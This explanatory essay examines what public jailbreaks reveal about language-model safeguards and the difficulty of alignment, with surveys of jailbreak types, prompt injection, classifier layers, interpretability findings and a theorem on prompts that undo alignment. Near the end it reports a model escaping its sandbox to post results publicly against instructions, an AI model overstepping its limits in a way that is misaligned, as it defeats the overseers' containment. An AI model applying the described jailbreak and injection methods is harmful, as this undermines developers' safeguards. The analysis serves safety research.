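# Publicly reported jailbreaks as a signal of how hard language-model safety is

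## What a jailbreak is and what a report of one could tell us

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models as assistants that answer questions, write code and operate other software. People could use some of the models' abilities to cause harm, so developers try to stop the models from doing things like writing malware or explaining how to make a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, lists the common types. A user may ask the model to play a character without restrictions, hide the request behind a translation or odd spelling, or lead up to it through a series of harmless questions. Other attacks fill the prompt with made-up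 examples of an assistant that complies, or add strings of characters that make the safety training fail.

People post new jailbreaks in public soon after most model releases. A reader could conclude from such a post that nobody knows how to give a model dependable values, that this developer's protections are poor, or that somebody will get hurt. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

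### The layers around a deployed model

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses against misuse, which is harm that a person does with a model's help. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sorts them by whether they affect the model itself, the system around it, who gets access, or how fast the developer fixes failures.

Access rules, which determine who may use which model, are the first barrier to a request for help with malware. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in June 2026 as two products: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners who work on cyber defence.

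Next, an input classifier checks the request. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. If the request passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline such requests (refusal training). If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic. It rescores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold.

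The remaining safeguards work more slowly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends and then bans accounts with repeated suspicious requests, reports the worst cases to the authorities, and pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Every 24 hours it retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks. It also checks identities to make it harder for banned users to return under another name. Real developers do some of this. Anthropic keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attacks after they happen, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

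Developers use several layers of defense because each layer misses some attacks, but an attack rarely gets past all of them. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that work, from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

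"Someone got past the safeguards" can describe quite different events. An attacker who talks a model out of its refusals has beaten refusal training, but the output classifier may still cut the answer short. If it doesn't, the developer may find the exchange later and close the account. How far the attacker gets past a classifier also matters. Developers deliberately set classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin, and a jailbreak may only get through requests that fall within it. In an assessment of its own model, Fable 5, Anthropic held at the end of June 2026 that the jailbreaks reported up to then had reached the safety margin or, at worst, some ambiguous requests beyond it.

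Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Refusal training is almost the only safeguard such a model has, and the AI Security Institute points out that users can train the refusals away. A jailbreak of an open-weight model shows much less than a jailbreak of a system with all its safeguards running.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. Clymer and colleagues define it as a way to rewrite a question, automatically or with trivial manual work, into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Sharma and colleagues require reliable success on the vast majority of queries in one domain, with highly detailed answers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard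 Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A method that worked on eight requests in ten would meet FAR.AI's definition but not that of Clymer and colleagues, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the definition used.

Breadth matters because difficult crimes take many steps. The usual worry about misuse is uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with other available tools. Sharma and colleagues think a model can give a non-expert significant uplift in chemical or biological weapons only if its information is accurate every time, since the non-expert cannot check it. They think the model must also help in specific detail with most of the questions that come up along the way. A universal jailbreak could supply all that, but a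 single forbidden paragraph could not. Davies, who leads attacks on models at the AI Security Institute, draws the same contrast in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) between a recipe that works consistently and a one-off toxic reply.

A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if an attacker needs only one answer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains remain dangerous, and Anthropic gives the example of a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software. An attacker who learned of that flaw from a model could do serious harm even if the jailbreak worked for little else.

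### Prompt injection is a different attack

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people often confuse the two.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system, but the trick works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this vulnerability and advises them to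 limit what the model can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not also have access to privileged tools.

Testers can measure prompt injection on its own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures measure how easily an outsider can hijack an assistant, not whether the assistant would help its own user build a weapon. A report that confuses these two risks is poor evidence about either of them.

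### From a post to a conclusion

A posted jailbreak leads to harm only if the bypass is real, the output is correct, the output adds to what someone could already do, and someone uses it.

The first can fail for ordinary reasons. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that worked once may not work again. When the improved classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer that follows such a notice is not a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sometimes the person claiming a jailbreak and the developer disagree about whether it was one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

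A model that has stopped refusing can still give a wrong answer. A novice who would use it would struggle to notice the error, as would nearly everyone who sees the screenshot.

A jailbreak can also produce a correct answer that gives the user nothing beyond what less capable models already offer. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. The rating scheme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a jailbreak of this kind a zero for capability gain, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains.

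The number of these steps a reader has to check depends on the conclusion they want to draw. To judge the safeguards, they can check only the first step without testing the recipe, but they also need some account of which layers failed and what it took to make them fail.

A jailbreak can be evidence about alignment, which means getting a model to have and act on the aims its developers intend, even if the answer it produces is wrong. But it matters a great deal which layer failed. A classifier is a separate system, so its misses are no evidence about the values of the model behind it. A failure of refusal training is more relevant, because the model itself tried to help with something its developers had trained it to refuse. How much such a failure reveals about the difficulty of alignment is debatable. The AI Security Institute treats misuse safeguards and alignment as separate lines of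 research, and notes that misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand a misaligned model that tries to subvert them.

Expected harm needs all four steps, and Clymer and colleagues show how one might calculate it. They write the risk from one kind of attack by novices as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The uplift from a safeguarded model is the risk with that model deployed minus the risk with no model at all. Safeguards enter through *p(t)*, by wasting the attacker's time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per unit of time to an unguarded model, then *r* requests take *r/Q*. With safeguards in place the same progress takes *r/Q + E(r)*, where *E(r)* is the time the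 attacker spends getting round them.

*E* can be much lower with a universal jailbreak than with narrow ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 requests. If each request needs its own narrow jailbreak, and each jailbreak takes three hours to find, *E* is 300 hours and many attackers will give up. With a universal jailbreak that takes 20 hours to find, *E* is 20 hours however many requests follow. Until the developer patches it, someone who copies it from a public post needs only a few minutes.

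Even then, the harm may not be immediate. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that completely defeated a developer's safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because the simulated attackers still had long projects to finish. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also applies poorly to cases where a few requests could do great damage, since the developer would have no time to react.

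### When a report counts as a signal

Suppose a report shows a real bypass of a newly released model. How much it should change our opinion of the safeguards depends on how much more likely the report was if the safeguards are weak than if they are strong. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds that the safeguards are weak by this ratio to get the updated odds.

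As a made-up example, suppose a public jailbreak appears within a week for 99% of weakly protected models and 90% of strongly protected ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model's protection was weak should raise that to only about 52% after seeing such a report, because a report was likely either way.

Suppose we time experts as they try to break the model, and that they need more than five hours for 60% of strongly protected models and 10% of weakly protected ones. A time over five hours is then six times as likely if the protection is strong, so seeing one raises a 50% belief that the protection is strong to 86%.

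| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability if weak | Probability if strong | Belief in strong protection, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak within a week | 99% | 90% | 48% |
| No public jailbreak within a week | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Experts need more than five hours | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Experts need five hours or less | 90% | 40% | 31% |

A first week without a reported jailbreak would be very informative, but on these numbers it would happen for only about one model in eighteen. Repeated reports don't strengthen the weak signal much either. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would together raise a 50% belief to 72%. Ten posts that share the same technique are far from independent, so they would raise it less.

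The effort a jailbreak takes can therefore be more informative than the fact that it exists. Davies reports that his team has broken every model it tried, one in about ten minutes and another, released six months later, in over seven hours. Recording only whether each model could be broken would make the two look equally safe. He also offers an explanation for why social media and developers' own safety reports seem to describe different products. Companies protect a few categories heavily, biological misuse above all, and leave others much easier to break, so a screenshot of toxic output and a reassuring test result can both be accurate for the same model.

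The time and money needed to find a jailbreak also need careful interpretation. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers, so a long break time is much better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's own values. Both measures also depend on who is searching and how. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200, because a search built on publicly documented techniques found none. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks.

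## Arguments about what jailbreaks show of how hard alignment is

Developers have spent years training models to refuse harmful requests, and people still find wordings that get past the refusals. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI, treats this record as a test of how easily alignment comes. The post argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values without much trouble because human writing is full of them. It names the AI researchers Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike among those who have voiced this kind of optimism. The argument goes roughly like this:

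1. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule, and a model meets it in countless forms in its training data.
2. Developers train for it heavily. Nobody who rates answers marks a nerve-agent recipe as a good one, and companies have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to stop jailbreaks.
3. Models seem to recognise that such requests are harmful, even while they comply.
4. They comply anyway when someone changes the wording, for instance by translating the request or putting it inside a coding task.
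5. So training taught them a stand-in for the rule, which produces the right refusals on requests like those in training and fails on others.
6. If capable models picked up human values easily, this rule should have been among the easiest to learn, so its failure counts against alignment by default.

The post calls this failure inner misalignment. The training signal rewards the right behaviour, but the model learns a different aim that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. The difference shows only when conditions change. To avoid disputes about what the rule covers, the post considers only blatant cases, such as a request for help with hacking a hospital.

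"Stand-in" could mean two things here. The model might have learned the rule imperfectly, so that it declines most harmful requests but misses some odd ones. Or it might have learned a different aim, which it would pursue given the chance. Jailbreaks are good evidence of imperfect learning. But the post starts from arguments that AI threatens human existence, which are about models with different aims. When a model answers a translated request, that doesn't show that it is pursuing any particular aim.

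A footnote in the post addresses a version of this objection, that jailbreaks are merely a failure of robustness, meaning that the model goes wrong only on inputs chosen to make it fail. The post replies that this doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. That reply depends heavily on whether models actually recognise the harm.

The strength of a jailbreak as evidence also depends on how hard the attacker had to search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly complies with one in 10,000 rewordings of a harmful request. Most people would say that it had learned the rule well, yet someone who tries 10,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. A jailbreak found that way is weak evidence against alignment by default. The post's examples are stronger evidence because they take so little effort. When one trick gets a model to comply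 with many harmful requests, the failure is probably systematic.

### Two mechanisms from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers much less of it. The model can therefore follow instructions in forms, such as an unusual text encoding, in which nobody trained it to refuse. This explanation is very close to the LessWrong argument.

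The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. Some attacks add a harmless-looking instruction about the answer's format that a normal refusal would violate. To refuse, the model would have to disobey that instruction and produce unlikely text, and other parts of its training discourage both.

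Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, most of them built on these ideas, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. On a further 317 requests, at least one attack worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. To test whether the details of an attack mattered, they also reversed one. Telling GPT-4 not to use the usual phrases of refusal worked on a quarter of the 32 requests, while the opposite instruction worked on none.

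A result about role-play best supports the LessWrong argument. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues put it in the same role-play, and it complied with harmful requests in other forms. It had learned to avoid a type of prompt, which does not reliably prevent harm.

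Competing objectives fit the LessWrong argument less well. According to the post, the training signal points the right way, so the fault must lie in what the model learned from it. Wei and colleagues traced the fault to the training objective. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on a method that rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original predictions about text, so safety always had to compete with staying close to those predictions. If Wei and colleagues are right, some jailbreaks show a model doing what its training as a whole rewarded. Alignment would still be hard, but part of the difficulty would be choosing what to reward.

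Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read one encoding, but GPT-4 could, and GPT-4 complied with about a third of the harmful requests written in it. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, so its safety training has to cover more. They concluded that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

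Later researchers kept the two mechanisms, though partly as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says that why safeguards fail remains poorly understood, and tries to refine the account by asking which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, and reports that tests of combined attacks support mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues had admitted that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because the companies kept the workings of their models private.

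Their doubt about scale has held up fairly well, since later tests found only a weak link between capability and robustness. But their conclusion about sophistication looks too strong, because Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most jailbreak attempts even though classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard.

### Whether the model was fooled

Someone who is tricked into doing harm isn't necessarily a bad person. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited *Ender's Game*, a novel in which adults trick a boy into destroying a planet by presenting the attack as a simulation. Another replied that the boy didn't know what he was doing, whereas a jailbroken model can recognize that the request is harmful. This commenter thought a better comparison would be a person who knows that murder is wrong but lets someone talk them into it.

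But some jailbreaks do rely on a false story that would make the request acceptable if it were true. A participant in the thread thought these show that a model is gullible rather than immoral, and even took them as a sign that models have absorbed some morality. A false moral excuse would be useless against a system with no moral considerations. The opposing commenter pointed to attacks made of apparent gibberish, which clearly don't work by giving the model a false belief that would justify the request.

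Researchers have tried to settle this by looking inside models. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones. The result is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it roughly indicates how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harm and a different one for refusal in three small open-weight models. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the user's text still mostly resembled those for harmful requests, but a few tokens later, where the decision to refuse normally forms, they resembled those for requests the model accepts.

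To check what the harm and refusal directions represented, Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each one could cause harm. The models tended to answer yes when the researchers pushed the activations along the harm direction, but still tended to answer no when they pushed along the refusal direction. They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of how harmful a request is.

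*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and kept tracking the readings as the model produced its answer.

| Type of attack | Harm reading, on the prompt | Refusal reading, on the prompt | Both readings, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an unrestricted character | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting the request | Low | High | High |
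| Hiding the request in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The rewriting and code attacks do seem to keep the model from detecting the harm while it processes the prompt. The character attack does not, because the harm reading is high from the start. In all three cases the model shows signs of detecting the harm once it starts writing, but it continues. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal then comes too late to change an answer already under way. So the deception objection correctly explains how some jailbreaks start, but not why the model continues.

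These readings are weaker evidence than a word like "knows" suggests. Chua and colleagues took their 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts from two different datasets, so the directions may partly reflect other differences between the datasets. Any model that can tell harmful text from harmless text will also contain some signal of this kind, whether or not that signal affects the model's aims.

Chua and colleagues then trained the models to make the harm and refusal signals rise together, both on the prompt and during the answer. Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, another open-weight model, without a loss of general ability. An optimist can point out that the models already had a usable concept of harm and that modest training made better use of it. But standard safety training had not reliably connected that concept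 to behaviour, and someone had to find this gap before it could be fixed.

### A model with many characters

A language model can write as many characters, and developers train it to answer as one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. One LessWrong commenter argued that only characters have aims, so only characters can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, a jailbreak that asks for a character without restrictions makes the model switch to a different character and leaves the assistant as well aligned as before. The question of whether the whole model is aligned would then have no single answer, because its characters differ in alignment as people differ in handedness.

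Someone who replied in the thread accepted most of this but denied that it rescues alignment by default, because the whole system has to be safe, whichever character answers. Alignment by default would therefore have to mean that developers can easily train an aligned assistant and keep it in charge when users try to dislodge it. Character-switching jailbreaks are strong evidence that keeping it in charge is not easy, while jailbreaks without a switch are weaker evidence that the assistant itself is not robustly aligned. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that models don't yet stay in the assistant character under attack, and pointed to new research on stabilising it.

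This seems the right way to resolve the dispute. The many-characters picture may explain how a jailbreak works, but a person harmed with a model's help is harmed just as much whichever character the model was playing.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) puts the idea of a model as a mixture of characters into mathematical form and uses it to prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can undo a model's alignment.

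They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then split the model's probability distribution over text into two parts:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here *P₋* is a badly behaved component, *P₊* is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Alignment training may make *α* tiny, but the theorem applies only if *α* is above zero.

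It also requires the bad component's average score to stay at or below some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. The two components must remain distinguishable too. For text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence must on average be more likely under that component than under the good one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities must average more than some number *β*, however long the text already is.

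If all this holds, then for any small *ε* there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ + ε*. A prompt of the following number of sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The mechanism is Bayes' rule again. Each sentence typical of the bad component raises the odds that the text comes from that component, and the model's next sentence reflects the new odds. If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 0.5, each such sentence multiplies the odds by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds become even when *e*^(0.5*n*) reaches a million, at *n* = 13.8/0.5, or about 28 sentences.

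| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 37 | 99% |

The model's behavior appears to barely change for most of the prompt, then turns bad within a few sentences. The prompt length needed depends on the logarithm of *α*, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 14 sentences. Other precautions also have a limited effect. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about nine more sentences in this example, according to the theorem. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because each refusal the model writes strengthens the good component.

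Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that real models may start to misbehave sooner. Nobody can extract the bad component from a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a substitute. For the trait they call agreeableness, they estimated that the odds of bad behaviour would become even after about three sentences, and the model's behaviour deteriorated at about that length. However, they tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from help with a weapon.

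Wolf and colleagues also estimated that *β* was about five times smaller in a version of the model without alignment training. This would mean that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they leave that as an open conjecture. *The AI Alignment Paradox* similarly claims that a more virtuous AI is easier to turn vicious.

The theorem is about an average score, and it guarantees only that some prompt can bring the whole model's average down to about that of its bad component. Suppose the bad component writes a terrible sentence (−1) 60% of the time and an excellent one (+1) the other 40%. Its average is −0.2, so some prompt can bring the whole model's average down to about −0.2. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular output, such as a correct recipe. One LessWrong commenter cited it as solid proof that a prompt can push the probability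 of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to 1, but retracted the claim after rereading the paper.

The theorem also applies only to the next sentence a model generates, and only if the model's parameters stay fixed and nobody adjusts its internal workings while it runs. It does not cover output classifiers, or a model from which training has completely removed the bad component, if such a model can be built.

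Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a bad input exists. Another commenter pointed out that this is true of all cryptography. A password is an input that opens a system, and the system is safe as long as finding the password takes too much effort. By the same reasoning, developers don't need to eliminate jailbreaks if they can make them hard enough to find.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes defence hopeless, but models don't yet meet the standard it sets. An attacker can learn from a half-compliant answer which wording to refine, whereas a wrong guess at a well-protected password gives no hint of the right one. Many techniques also carry over from one model to the next. The AI Security Institute's break times are minutes or hours, far less than good encryption would take to break.

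### Whether a jailbreak is a form of control

Belrose and Pope, who are more optimistic, say that jailbreaks are no evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. The developer steers the model through training, the user then steers it through a prompt, and the model usually follows whichever came last. Pope compares this to a ping-pong match, where nobody would blame the ball for changing direction. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that their essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

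Sam Marks commented on Byrnes's post that he didn't really understand the point. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the argument said that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so the examples still show a human in control. The defender allowed for exceptions, such as an AI agent that jailbreaks other models to reach its own goal.

Belrose and Pope are right that a jailbroken model has not escaped human control. But alignment concerns what developers intend, and they intend the model to keep to its rules even when a user tries to make it break them. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", so resisting such pressure is part of the definition. A model that obeys whoever prompted it last may be easy to control, but a developer with millions of users is trying to prevent that behavior.

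Some of Belrose and Pope's critics didn't want to defend the jailbreak argument either. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* says that people who worry about existential risk don't make this argument. By 2026 at least one of them was making it, since the LessWrong post describes its writer as having been fairly convinced of inner misalignment from the outset.

### What alignment training is for

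Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, think people alarmed by jailbreaks expect the wrong thing from alignment training. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Narayanan and colleagues credit it with largely stopping chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users, which earlier models did readily. Jailbreaks don't undo this protection, because people who jailbreak a chatbot do so deliberately.

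Narayanan and colleagues call alignment training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) that removing refusals had been very complicated a year earlier but could now be done with a phone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that society should defend what attackers would target, such as social media and software. A later essay on the same site, *AI safety is not a model property*, adds that aligning models still has its uses, but that safety work has to extend far beyond the model.

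Most of this is sensible advice on defence. The part about open-weight models holds only for abilities those models have. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5 to trusted partners makes sense only if attackers cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. The argument also does little to rebut the LessWrong post, because a jailbreak of ChatGPT may show that training failed to instil a simple rule even if it is useless to a terrorist group that has its own altered model.

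Narayanan and colleagues accept that alignment will matter more as AI systems gain autonomy, and they don't claim to know whether current methods can become secure enough. In a footnote they add that the question of rogue AI is moot, because society will have to prepare for well-resourced people misusing AI long before AI goes rogue. This is a reason to work on misuse first, but a defence that works against people with AI tools may not work against a system that acts on its own initiative inside the organisation that runs it.

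### If jailbreaks stopped

The LessWrong post concedes that its argument doesn't work in reverse. If developers solved jailbreaks, that would be at most weak evidence that alignment is easy, because succeeding after many years of trial and error is different from succeeding easily at the start. AISafety.info's introductory page, *What is "jailbreaking" a large language model (LLM)?*, calls jailbreaking a good illustration that alignment is hard, but says that preventing it would not be enough, because future models might still have problems such as deception. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes staged tests in which models have already lied and sabotaged tasks without anyone jailbreaking them.

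Developers could also stop jailbreaks with better classifiers, without changing what the model has learned. To find out whether alignment had improved, someone would have to test the model with the classifiers switched off.

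## The case for finding failures before systems gain more control

People who disagree about what jailbreaks show about alignment can still agree that it is better to find them now than later. When a model mostly answers questions, a failure usually produces bad text, which has no effect until a person acts on it. But companies increasingly sell models as agents that run code, spend money or operate infrastructure with little supervision, and an agent that fails can do damage before anyone notices. If agents have the same weaknesses as chatbots, finding a weakness in a chatbot gives developers more time to fix it and some practice in fixing similar ones. By this argument, people who publicly jailbreak chatbots do some good, whatever their motives.

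The argument assumes that later failures share a cause with the early ones, and that the early ones do as little harm as they appear to. It also assumes that developers learn something from a fix that applies beyond the case at hand, and that they act on it.

### From ChatGPT to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users got past its safeguards within a day. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected their methods. Besides having fun, its writer wanted people to learn "the full futility of this type of approach". If a model has a capability, users will find a way to reach it, and adjusting the model's outputs won't remove it. The lesson is that developers should look for a better method rather than block each trick.

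There was also a practical case for letting the public try to jailbreak ChatGPT. Anyone could already use a search engine to find most of what a jailbroken ChatGPT would explain, so the harm was small, and a visible failure by a famous product could attract researchers to the problem.

OpenAI came to make a similar argument. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's account of how its thinking changed. OpenAI once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. It thought all it could do was practise for that moment, so it treated weak systems with great caution and held back GPT-2, an early model, for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The policy depends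 heavily on the series being gradual, because nobody can study a failure in the current system if it first appears in the next one.

In *Jailbreaking*, the security researcher Van hamme concedes that companies don't care much about jailbreaks and are partly right not to. A jailbroken chatbot revealed little that search engines and textbooks didn't, and a serious attacker would rather alter an open-weight model than keep looking for prompts. But he expects the stakes to rise as models take over software engineering, payments and communication, so he sees today's jailbreaks as a testing ground for later defences.

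Practice in defending against prompts becomes more relevant as agents spread, because an outsider who uses prompt injection to hijack somebody else's agent can't alter the model. His point that attackers will alter open-weight models doesn't apply to this kind of attack.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) makes a recent version of the argument. OpenAI staff had been using a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task they told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted publicly. OpenAI suspended access and turned this and similar failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions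 for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole piece of work and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged all the failures they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

### Attacking agents with the methods used on chatbots

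Experiments can partly answer whether lessons from chatbots carry over to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their rules, and the winners shared $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the organisers hid which model was which. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and some rules, and gave the attackers a goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to open only the current user's, and the attacker had to get somebody else's. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

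The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is only 3.4%, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the attackers targeted. The paper's success rates, shown below, are higher because they are measured per session, and a session could apparently include several attempts.

| What the attacker wanted | Attack typed into the chat | Attack hidden in material the agent reads |
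|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of a forbidden goal | 7.0% | no figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The typed attacks most resemble ordinary jailbreaks, and they worked least often. Years of training against jailbreaks may have helped, though nobody ran the same competition on agents without that training. The hidden attacks, a form of prompt injection, worked nearly five times as often, and almost nine times as often for prohibited actions, which are what people fear most from agents. Such attacks matter much less for a chatbot that reads only what its user types. The scenarios differed somewhat between the two kinds of attack, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that agents are weakest against the attacks that developers had the least practice defending against in chatbots.

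The attacks carried over well to other behaviours and models. Common successful attacks used text made to look like the developer's instructions, the model's own reasoning or a notice that a new session had begun. All of these work because agents, like chatbots, have no boundary between instructions and other text. One reusable template got Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of the behaviours tested, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the others.

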